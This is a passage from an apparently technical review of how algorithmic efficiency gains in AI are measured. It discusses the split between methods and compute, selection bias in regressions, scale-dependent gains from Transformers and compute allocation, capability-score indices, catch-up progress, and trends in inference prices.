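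They tested whether the pace of progress had changed by fitting one rate before a cutoff year and another after it. With a cutoff at the start of 2017, the later rate was much faster, but moving the cutoff to a neighbouring year removed most of the difference. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of a large acceleration. They estimate that the Transformer, which appeared in 2017, gave a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6 times (interval 4.3 to 34.5), or about two years of progress at the average rate.

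### Dividing the credit between methods and compute

Between 2014 and 2023, a halving time of 7.5 months compounds to an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times. Ho and colleagues compare this with growth in physical compute of roughly a million times. Together, the two increased effective compute 22 billion times. Measured in doublings, methods contributed about 14 and physical compute about 20, so a little under 60% of the growth came from physical compute.

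The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000 times, and few researchers in 2014 could have trained a model large enough for the comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) adds up the gains from individual innovations and can account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales.

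Growth in effective compute is different from improvement in scores, and how much of an improvement is credited to compute or to methods can depend on which changes first. In the invented table, the error falls by 1.28, from 4.00 in the top left to 2.72 in the bottom right. If compute rises first, it accounts for 0.82 of the fall and methods for the remaining 0.46. If methods improve first, they account for 0.58 and compute for 0.70. Neither order is more correct. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result, averages each cause's share over all orders, which gives compute 0.76 (59%) and methods 0.52 (41%).

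Erdil and Besiroglu used this rule for vision, and Ho and colleagues used it for language. Some of their comparisons are below. For language, the middle figure is the share due to larger models, because the language formula uses model size where the vision formula uses compute.

| Comparison | Methods | Compute or model size | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision: AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none added |
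| Vision: AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| Vision: ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Language: 2012 recurrent network to 2016 LSTM | 44% | 17% | 40% |
| Language: 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 | 24% | 50% | 26% |
| Language: 2018 Transformer to GPT-2 | 5% | 57% | 38% |

In vision, Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of the overall improvement to methods, 45% to compute and 10% to data. In language, Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement to scaling and 5–40% to methods.

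These percentages depend heavily on which two models an analyst compares. The share for methods is smaller in later comparisons. Ho and colleagues think faster growth in compute spending, especially around 2018 and 2019, is a more likely explanation than researchers running out of ideas. If methods kept improving steadily while compute grew faster, methods would account for a smaller share of total progress. Their test for a change of pace supports this explanation, since it shows no slowdown after the Transformer. A low share for methods is therefore compatible with a short halving time, so a share of 5% does not mean that algorithmic progress was slow.

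### Separating the effect of compute from that of time

Estimation is harder with real data than with the invented table, because real data mostly lack two of the table's four corners. Hardly anyone trained a very large language model in 2015, and researchers at the frontier in 2018 had little reason to publish a tiny one. Compute and date therefore rise together, which Epoch AI lists as one of the main limits on the analysis of language models.

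Suppose that only the small 2015 model and the large 2018 model exist. The error falls from 4.00 to 2.72, and the regression has to divide this fall between a hundredfold increase in compute and three years of better methods. Many divisions fit perfectly:

| Assumed exponent a | Halving time | Share of the fall due to compute, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 5 months | 48% |
| 0.05 | 8 months | 60% |
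| 0.06 | 14 months | 72% |

A small change in the exponent nearly triples the halving time. In real datasets, compute varies somewhat within each year, which narrows the range of plausible halving times, and a larger dataset would narrow it further. But this variation helps only if models from the same year differ in compute and not in the quality of their methods.

That condition is the target of Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The augmented scaling law gives every developer in a given year the same efficiency. In reality some have better methods than others, and they choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. Whitfill adds a term ε for the quality of a developer's methods relative to the average for that year. With only the data term, the true relationship is

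ln L = ln B − β ln D − b(t − t₀) − βε

where B is a constant and b the yearly fall in the loss. The regression leaves out ε, because nobody observes it. If developers with large datasets also tend to have good methods, the regression credits their low losses to the data. The estimate of β comes out too high, b comes out too low, and algorithmic progress looks slower than it was. If developers with good methods feel less need to scale up, everything reverses and progress looks too fast. Whitfill finds both stories plausible and does not choose between them.

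The bias could be large. Whitfill simulated results using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' collection. He set the true growth rate at 0.45 log points a year, a halving time of about 18 months. The regression estimated a rate of 0.165 (50 months) when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 0.93 (9 months) when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

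Controlled experiments, in which one team trains models of different sizes with the same methods, give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. This is some evidence that their estimate is too low. The rate of progress is b divided by β, so if their β were nine times too small, progress would look nine times too fast, and the corrected halving time would be 6 years instead of 8 months.

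Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, and it is probably a poor estimate. The experimental exponent describes only the part of the loss above the irreducible floor E. Ho and colleagues' preferred formula has no floor, so their exponent describes the whole loss, which falls proportionally more slowly. Dividing their yearly improvement by the experimental exponent therefore combines a change in the whole loss with an exponent for only part of it. Ho and colleagues found similar exponents when they refitted their formula with a floor, but the fitted floor was close to zero, so this barely tests whether the floor matters. Another explanation they offer for the gap is that about 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which the competing scaling laws have similar slopes and are hard to tell apart.

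The objection stands even if nine is wrong. The interval of 2 to 22 months accounts for random variation and the choice of formula, but not for selection bias, because resampling a biased dataset reproduces the bias. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the first-named author of the language-model paper, called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that efficiency improves severalfold each year, partly because different approaches agree that progress is fast. But most of these approaches rely on published results and so share the problem, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Whitfill proposes running experiments that vary compute or methods at random, or finding an event that changed developers' compute for reasons unrelated to their methods. A chip shortage that affected only some companies might qualify.

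### Noise and coverage in the language benchmarks

Loss falls slowly with compute, so small errors in measuring loss become large errors in estimated efficiency. At a loss of 3, reducing perplexity by 10% reduces loss by only 3.5%. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, achieving that reduction through compute alone would take twice as much compute.

Published perplexities can easily differ by 10% for reasons unrelated to model quality. Ho and colleagues report effects of about this size from undoing quirks in how WikiText-103 splits up words, and from changing how far evaluators move a model's window along the text at each step. Switching from whole words to word fragments lowered the perplexity of one older network by about 30%, which by the same arithmetic looks like a more than tenfold gain in compute. Including Wikipedia and other high-quality text in the training data of one 1.3-billion-parameter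 model lowered its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59.

Random differences of this kind would only widen the interval. Ho and colleagues expect most of them to be random, and they argue that a yearly improvement of around 10% in perplexity is too large to come from changing evaluation habits. But some changes went in one direction. The switch to word fragments happened largely once, around the time of the first GPT models, and they concede that it may exaggerate progress in that period. Models also began to read longer stretches of text at a time. They roughly calculate that this lowered the loss each year by 10–60% as much as algorithmic progress did. Whether that counts as an evaluation artefact or real progress is partly a matter of definition, since better methods made the longer stretches practical.

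The three benchmarks also amount to only two test texts, because WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 use the same test set. The estimated rate is therefore for progress at predicting a small sample of English prose. Data from before 2017 are sparse.

Prediction loss is also very heavily targeted, because training a language model consists of lowering this same quantity on the training text. Many of the early models in the dataset trained only on the benchmark's own training portion. The 8-month estimate therefore measures how fast methods improved at what researchers were directly optimising. The dataset contains no untargeted task, so more data of the same kind would not yield a transfer ratio. Because loss is an average over every token, a given reduction could come from better handling of common phrases, rare names or chains of reasoning, and the average does not show which.

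These estimates cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho and colleagues leave out later improvements such as fine-tuning and prompting a model to reason in steps, which can greatly improve its performance on mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting Wikipedia. Including them can change the estimated rate substantially. For models from 2023 to 2025, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, compared with about 3 a year for pre-training in Ho and colleagues' data.

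## How the result depends on the score chosen and the scale of training

The measured halving time depends on the score at which researchers compare old and new methods. Epoch AI raises this problem with fixed performance thresholds, including the one Hernandez and Brown used. Developers can soon reach an easy score by scaling up older models, so newer methods seem to have contributed little. At a hard score, newer methods seem to explain almost all the progress, because an early model might need enormous compute to reach it. Epoch AI estimates that in image classification, the choice between an easy and a hard threshold can change the measured pace of progress about tenfold.

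An old method may never reach some scores. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for ImageNet, AlexNet's data term of 0.86 keeps its accuracy below 86% however much compute a developer uses, so the formula gives an infinite compute saving for a newer model that scores 90%.

Nobody has trained AlexNet-era networks to today's scores, so estimates for the highest scores rely on fitted curves, which Epoch AI warns may extend beyond the region where they are valid. Hernandez and Brown found similar rates at AlexNet's and ResNet-50's scores, but this is weak evidence against the criticism because their ResNet-50 comparison covers only the last four years of the series. Progress could have been faster at the harder score but slower overall in those years, so that the two effects cancelled out.

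### How one invention can yield many halving times

When a new method benefits more from extra compute than the old one did, its scaling curve is steeper on logarithmic axes. Because the two curves are not parallel, the efficiency gain depends on the score at which researchers measure it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that error falls in proportion to C^(−0.05) under an old method and C^(−0.06) under a new one, and that both have the same error at some small starting budget. To cut the error by a factor r, the old method needs r^(1/0.05), or r^20, times the starting budget. The new method needs r^(1/0.06), or about r^16.7, times the starting budget, so it cuts the required budget by a factor of about r^3.3. For the last column of the table, suppose also that the new method appeared five years after the old one.

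| Target | Old method's budget | New method's budget | Saving | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error 10% lower | 8.2 times the start | 5.8 times | 1.4 times | about 10 years |
| Error halved | 1.05 million times | 104,000 times | 10 times | 18 months |
| Error quartered | 1.1 trillion times | 11 billion times | 100 times | 9 months |

All three rows describe the same invention. With a better slope, the gain keeps growing as the target gets harder, for as long as the power laws hold. The gain is also scale-dependent, meaning that it grows with the size of the training run. Each tenfold increase in the new method's compute raises the saving by a factor of about 1.6.

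Language models have an irreducible loss E, so the same arithmetic applies to the excess loss above it. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, writes the compute needed for a target loss L as proportional to (L − E)^(−1/κ), where κ is the scaling exponent. At Lu's illustrative value of κ = 0.063, halving the excess loss takes about 60,000 times as much compute. Raising κ to 0.07 would cut that requirement to about a third, so small differences in slope greatly change the compute needed over the ranges forecasters consider.

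### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether real methods behave like this, to find the source of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain implied by Ho and colleagues' halving time of about 8 months. They use a function f(C) instead of a single compute-equivalent gain. The new method needs compute C/f(C) to match what the old method achieves with compute C. If f is constant, the gain is the same at every scale.

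They began with ablation experiments, removing or replacing one component of a model and retraining it. The model was a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on web text. For each variant, they tried several learning rates and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach. This is an easy target, equivalent to a perplexity of about 200.

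| Newer component | What it replaces | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block's main operation | Normalisation after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimiser | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU activation (the non-linear step within a layer) | GeLU activation | 1.17 times |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 times |
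| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05 times |

These gains are small, and they overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer that reverses the changes to normalisation, word-order encoding, activation and learning-rate schedule all at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but they measured only 1.33 times. They compare this to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Removing one component from a modern network can likewise exaggerate how much it contributed to progress. The size of the overlap is uncertain, though, because the figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7, much closer to the prediction.

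The complete move from a pre-Transformer network to the modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain at this loss. Gundlach and colleagues combine this with published estimates for three improvements they did not test: better data (about 3 times), better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6 times) and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of the network's parameters for each token (2 times). Multiplying the four gains gives about 76, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

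### Comparing slopes

To see whether larger runs could explain the difference, they trained modern Transformers and Retro Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. An LSTM, the standard language network before 2017, processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a Transformer can draw directly on any earlier token in the passage. All the networks trained on the same web text with the same tokens. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, which are older Nvidia data-centre chips.

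Gundlach and colleagues subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute from 10^16 FLOP upwards. The exponents were 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The improvements since 2017 therefore barely changed the slope, while the switch from LSTM to Transformer made it much steeper. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a total loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at 4.4. The fitted exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute more than doubles its efficiency advantage over the LSTM.

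Extending the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives an advantage of about 77 times, above the whole range Ho and colleagues estimated for the Transformer. Earlier research is mixed on whether architecture changes the slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite two studies that found little change in exponents across architectures or optimisers, and one on speech that, like their own study, found steeper scaling for Transformers than for LSTMs.

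They identify a second scale-dependent gain, from dividing compute better between parameters and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following their advice would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally.

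Gundlach and colleagues did not run an experiment on this change. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law as correct,

L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

and calculated the loss that Kaplan's division would produce at each budget. They then worked out how much compute the better division needs for the same loss. By their formula, the gain is about 1.2 times at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18 times at 10^24. The slopes of the individual terms are the same in both cases. The gain grows because Kaplan's advice leaves large models increasingly short of data. Whether developers actually followed the advice is unclear for many models, so the calculation shows what the correction could have been worth and not what it was worth in practice.

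### Extending the results to 2023

Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1 times a year, and the trend line that Gundlach and colleagues use reaches 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in 2023. At that scale, their estimate has three parts:

| Source | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's division of compute | 352 times |
| Better division between parameters and data | 3.7 times |
| Scale-independent improvements, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 times |
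| Total | about 3,360 times |

The two scale-dependent changes multiply to about 1,309, which is 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The paper's first version, from November 2025, gave about 6,930 for the total and about 2,700 for the scale-dependent changes. The revision roughly halved both figures without changing the argument.

A total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000, which covers 2014 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokens, a long tail of small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference. But they compare progress from 2012 to 2023. At the rate they quote, 2.83 times a year, eleven years would give about 93,000, which is about 28 times 3,360. The gap is 6.5 times only if both series start in 2014, which is defensible because none of the improvements Gundlach and colleagues count dates from before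 2017.

The total is very sensitive to the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents. Gundlach and colleagues varied this difference by 25% in each direction. When they kept the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, which correspond to halving times of 15 and 9 months over eleven years. When they changed only the exponent, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, or halving times of 32 and 6 months. The narrower range is more informative, because changing only the exponent also changes the predicted loss for runs they had already measured. In both cases, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

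### How far to trust the extrapolation

The statistical errors on the exponents are at most 0.001, but they measure only how well a line fits the small runs. The LSTM runs stop at around 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 estimate is for runs about five orders of magnitude larger. Epoch AI's Anson Ho calls this kind of extrapolation heroic and points out that the scale-dependence could change with scale. The Transformer's advantage might stop growing or start growing faster between those two scales.

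Tuning is another weakness. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate for both in the same way, but better settings for large LSTMs might reduce the gap. They also used a single-layer LSTM throughout. A two-layer version did worse at every size they tried, but one layer may not be best with a million times more compute. If LSTMs can scale better than this one did, the estimated gain is too high.

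Their closeness to Ho and colleagues' estimate does not strongly confirm either. Whitfill's argument about selection bias implies that 22,000 could be much too high, in which case there is less progress to explain. The slope experiments are still good evidence that some gains depend on scale, but they are poor evidence for any particular total.

Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, kept the scale fixed and also varied the data. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain and the newer data a 12-fold gain.

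Measured together, the improvements multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, a halving time of about 18 months. Over six years that is a 15-fold gain, a third of what multiplying 3.7 by 12 would give. Patel and Han note that this is much slower than Ho and colleagues' rate of about 3 times a year, and suggest small scale as one reason. Their experiment can't isolate the effect of scale, because it also differs from Ho and colleagues' study in covering different years, omitting better tokens and using benchmark scores instead of loss.

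They also describe progress that can't be measured in small training runs. In their view, many changes to model design mattered because they kept very large runs from failing, for example by keeping the adjustments made during training from growing out of control. Such a change may save no computing power in a small run that would have succeeded anyway, even though a large run would fail without it.

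Gains can also shrink with scale. Patel and Han suspect that carefully filtered data helps small models most, since large ones have room to learn from lower-quality text too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, not filtering at all is best. Small experiments may therefore understate the value of a new architecture and overstate the value of better filtering.

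### Why a calendar trend may need growing compute

When gains depend on scale, measured efficiency can rise every year without any new methods. In log points, the yearly growth is roughly

measured growth = n + s × k

where n is the growth from new methods at a fixed scale, k is the growth in training compute, and s is the rate at which the existing advantage rises with compute.

Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which n is zero. They imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same methods every year but more compute. The efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, or 0.49 log points. Since compute grows 4.1 times a year, k is 1.41 and s is about 0.35. If compute only doubled each year, the gain would grow by 27% a year, and if compute stopped growing, so would the gain. The gain over an ordinary Transformer is always 2 times, so it doesn't grow. The measured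 rate of progress therefore depends on which old method researchers choose for comparison.

This is a problem for estimates that fit efficiency against the date, as Ho and colleagues' does. Their formula uses the same rate of progress at every scale, so it may attribute gains from larger training runs to the passage of time. If it does, the 8-month halving time holds only while compute keeps growing as it did in their data. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) predicts that growth in training compute will slow by around 2029 because of limits on investment or chip manufacturing, and suggests that AI progress might slow two or three years later.

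Forethought estimates the size of the effect from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold when compute followed its historical path (a halving time of about 7 months), but only 155-fold when compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP (about 13 months). Almost all of the gain at fixed scale came from the one-time switch from LSTMs to Transformers, without which progress would look far slower. On the other hand, the calculation treats mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, while Forethought cites two studies that found gains growing with compute, one reporting 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10^20.

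The difference matters for proposals to limit AI development. Forethought discusses a proposal to cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and restrict research, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If much of that fall came from larger runs, progress under the cap would be slower than threefold a year, and the research restrictions would be less necessary.

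Progress could continue after compute stops growing, even if past gains depended on scale. Epoch AI's Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year before his 2026 essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Forethought adds that if past gains depended on scale, the past is a poorer guide to progress under fixed compute, which could be slower or faster than the record suggests. Developers who have just reached a very large scale may find many methods that work only at that scale, even if their compute then stays constant. A forecaster who accepts scale-dependence should therefore lower their central estimate of progress under fixed compute and be less certain of it.

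### What this implies for tasks trained at another scale

Progress should be slower on tasks whose models are trained with much less compute than frontier language models, even if every new method works on them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, methods may have improved only about 20-fold in ten years. At that rate, the compute needed halves every 28 months, compared with every 11 months for their total at 2023's scale. Both figures are for the same kind of text and the same measure of loss.

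Researchers could easily mistake such a difference for poor transfer. Suppose efficiency on a neglected task improves at 40% of the rate for frontier language models, and the models used for that task are a million times smaller. Scale could explain the entire shortfall, so a transfer ratio of 0.4 would be weak evidence about whether the methods suit the task. A fair comparison needs training runs of similar size, or at least an estimate of how the gain changes with size on each task.

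A steeper slope implies a larger advantage over old methods for a task that needs more compute than anyone has yet used, such as training transformative AI in Cotra's forecast. But the forecast may already include much of that advantage. At 10^26 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues' formula puts the gain from dividing compute correctly at about 130 times, and a developer who already divides it correctly can't gain it again. A forecaster who starts from an estimate of the compute needed with today's methods has to know how much future methods will improve on them at the scale of the task. The forecaster can't learn this from measured progress since the LSTM, and may not learn it from small experiments either, because a method with a better slope can look unremarkable until the runs are large.

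## Measuring progress by capability scores, prices and task length

People now use AI models mainly to write software, solve problems and answer questions. Accuracy at classifying photographs and loss on Wikipedia text measure these abilities only indirectly. Researchers have therefore tried broader measures: a combined score across many benchmarks, the price of reaching a given score, and the length of the tasks a model can complete.

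### One score from many benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models answer nearly everything correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gets round this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. Its formula is

score = S(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and S is the S-shaped curve that Erdil and Besiroglu used for ImageNet. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

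The team estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks they were tested on. Since only the difference between C and D matters, the team had to choose a zero point. They gave WinoGrande, an easy test by current standards, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande.

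Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 a year. To separate methods from compute, the team assumes that

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the capability gained per log point of compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Since compute and date rise together, the team estimated k within families of models that one developer had trained at different sizes with the same recipe. Only three families had enough data: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. Their average k is 0.168.

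Subtracting k × ln F from a model's capability gives its b. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. At that rate, it halves every four to five months.

The result depends heavily on k. Using the k from LLaMA 2 alone gives an estimate of 4 times a year, compared with 5 for LLaMA and 20 for Llama 3.1. With statistical error, the range is 1 to 50. A low k raises the estimate in two ways, because it attributes more of the rise in capability to methods and makes each unit of that rise equivalent to more compute. The team distrusts the result from Llama 3.1, which has the lowest k, but found no strong reason to drop it.

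They also tried approaches that do not depend on these families. In one, they directly compared models with nearly the same capability and calculated how much less compute the later one used. Epoch AI lists the central result as 10 times a year, with individual estimates from 2 to 400. This comparison doesn't use k, but it relies on few models, and two models released close together can give an absurd yearly rate, as GPT-5 and Grok 4 did. An ordinary regression gives 20 times a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. These checks support a rate of several times a year but don't narrow it down much.

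Epoch AI's Anson Ho gives a simpler example. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. He compares this improvement with how much earlier GPT models improved with extra compute, and estimates an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

A combined score also hides differences between skills. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The weights are also partly arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. The estimate of 6 times a year is therefore an average over the tests that Epoch AI happened to collect, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes as probably tilted towards mathematics and reasoning. The estimate also assumes that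 k is constant, which rules out scale-dependent gains.

### Catching up with an earlier model

MIRI's much faster estimate of 16 to 60 times a year is for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that was once at the frontier. MIRI selected models from 2023 to 2025, taking their training compute from Epoch AI and their scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, it fitted a line through the models that set a new record for the least training compute at that score.

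| Index score to reach | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16 times |
| 20 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9 times |
| 25 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 times |
| 35 | January to September 2025 | 26 times |
| 45 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 times |

The median across all the scores is 16 times a year. The figure of 60 is rounded from 57, a weighted average taken on a logarithmic scale, with weights that MIRI chose by judgement. The score of 45 raises this average a lot, because seven months of data at that score imply a 30,000-fold yearly fall. Without it, the same weights give about 25. The median is the better summary because one extreme value barely affects it.

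Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the combined score, first objected that the result was due mainly to two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. He withdrew the objection after a recalculation without them gave a weighted average of 44 and left the median at 16. He still considers the estimates too high, because later models are more likely to have been trained with benchmarks in mind or to have seen the questions, and because reasoning models reach a given score partly by using more compute when they run. But he agrees that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up progress. He forecast that the compute needed for a score of 65 would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, which MIRI's analyst also thought quite likely.

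The analysis is also uncertain because it leaves out many proprietary models, whose compute nobody outside the companies can estimate well. OpenAI's o1, for example, probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute. If so, the analysis starts from too high a compute figure at that level and overstates how steeply the compute needed then fell.

Later developers can benefit from a leader's work, which probably explains much of the gap between 6 and 16 or more. Once a strong model exists, a developer can train a smaller one on its answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting excludes the larger model's training compute, so the saving looks like a 30-fold improvement in efficiency. Developers can also use a strong model to write or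 filter training data for other models, and its release shows competitors that the result is possible.

The estimate of 6 excludes distilled models and follows models at the frontier of capability, whose developers mostly aim for the highest score. Catch-up estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches an older score. When the Epoch AI and DeepMind team instead followed the models with the best methods for their date, whatever their capability, its estimate rose from 6 to 9. Catch-up estimates need not be higher than frontier estimates, however. MIRI notes that if extra compute brings rapidly diminishing returns at the frontier, a better method could save more there than it does for models that are catching up.

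Which rate matters depends on the question. Catch-up progress is the relevant measure for a government worried about how soon small developers can copy a dangerous model. It is a poor guide to the compute needed to train the first transformative AI, because no stronger model would exist to learn from.

### The price of a fixed score

Prices offer another way to measure efficiency, and they are public even when a model's training compute is secret. They mostly reflect the cost of inference. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

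ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is the date in years and logit(score) is the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. For example, a β₂ of −1.67 means that the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

A falling price can also reflect cheaper chips or smaller profit margins. To limit the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues fitted a separate trend for open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of computation. They then divided this trend by the yearly fall in hardware costs to account for cheaper chips. In most of their estimates, they also left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

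| Benchmark | Models | Price fall per year | Net of hardware | 90% interval, net of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | All, filtered | 5.3 times | 3.7 times | 1.7–8.1 |
| | Open, filtered | 4.6 times | 3.2 times | 1.5–6.8 |
| | Open, unfiltered | 1.2 times | 0.85 times | 0.4–1.7 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | All, filtered | 11.7 times | 8.2 times | 3.7–18.1 |
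| | Open, filtered | 4.7 times | 3.3 times | 1.4–7.9 |
| | Open, unfiltered | 2.7 times | 1.9 times | 1.0–3.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | All, filtered | 4.7 times | 3.3 times | 0.5–22.5 |

Gundlach and colleagues' headline estimate of about 3 times a year comes from the filtered open models. Without the filter, the science benchmark shows no clear improvement. They plausibly suggest that this is because many developers aim for speed or other abilities instead of cheap benchmark scores. The filter also makes the estimate resemble earlier ones that track record-setting models. But it keeps a later model only if that model is cheaper or better than its predecessors, so the rate describes the best available offer, not the typical new model.

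The hardware adjustment has a smaller problem. Gundlach and colleagues treat hardware costs as falling by 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.43. But the Epoch AI estimate they cite is a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, which would mean dividing by 1.3. That would raise the science figure from 3.2 to 3.5, a small change compared with the interval.

Price declines also vary widely by task and score. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the price per token fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the threshold. For GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7 in the lowest. They also cite a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2 on another.

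Gundlach and colleagues price the whole test, which is one reason they find slower declines than Cottier and colleagues. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, so it can cost less per token but more per question. If the price per token falls tenfold while a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the bill rises tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of matching an older score fell.

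Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from 21,024 list prices between February 2024 and August 2026. The index uses a combined capability score, much like the one above, to estimate how the price of a token changes when capability stays the same. From January 2025 to July 2026 this price fell by 0.51 log points a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), a factor of about 1.7. Individual models hardly became cheaper, and nearly all the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

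This is much slower than the 5- to 10-fold declines in *The Price of Progress*, partly because Zhu averages over models of all qualities instead of following the cheapest model at a given score. The figure also includes cheaper hardware. Dividing 1.7 by 1.3 to remove the hardware effect leaves about 1.3 times a year for everything else, though list prices may not reflect discounts.

Zhu found no clear decline in the price per completed task, since every interval included zero. This is only weak evidence that tasks have not become cheaper, because the token counts came from a single set of measurements in mid-2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months. The counts also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the cost frontier in a larger collection by Emberson and Roodman. Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

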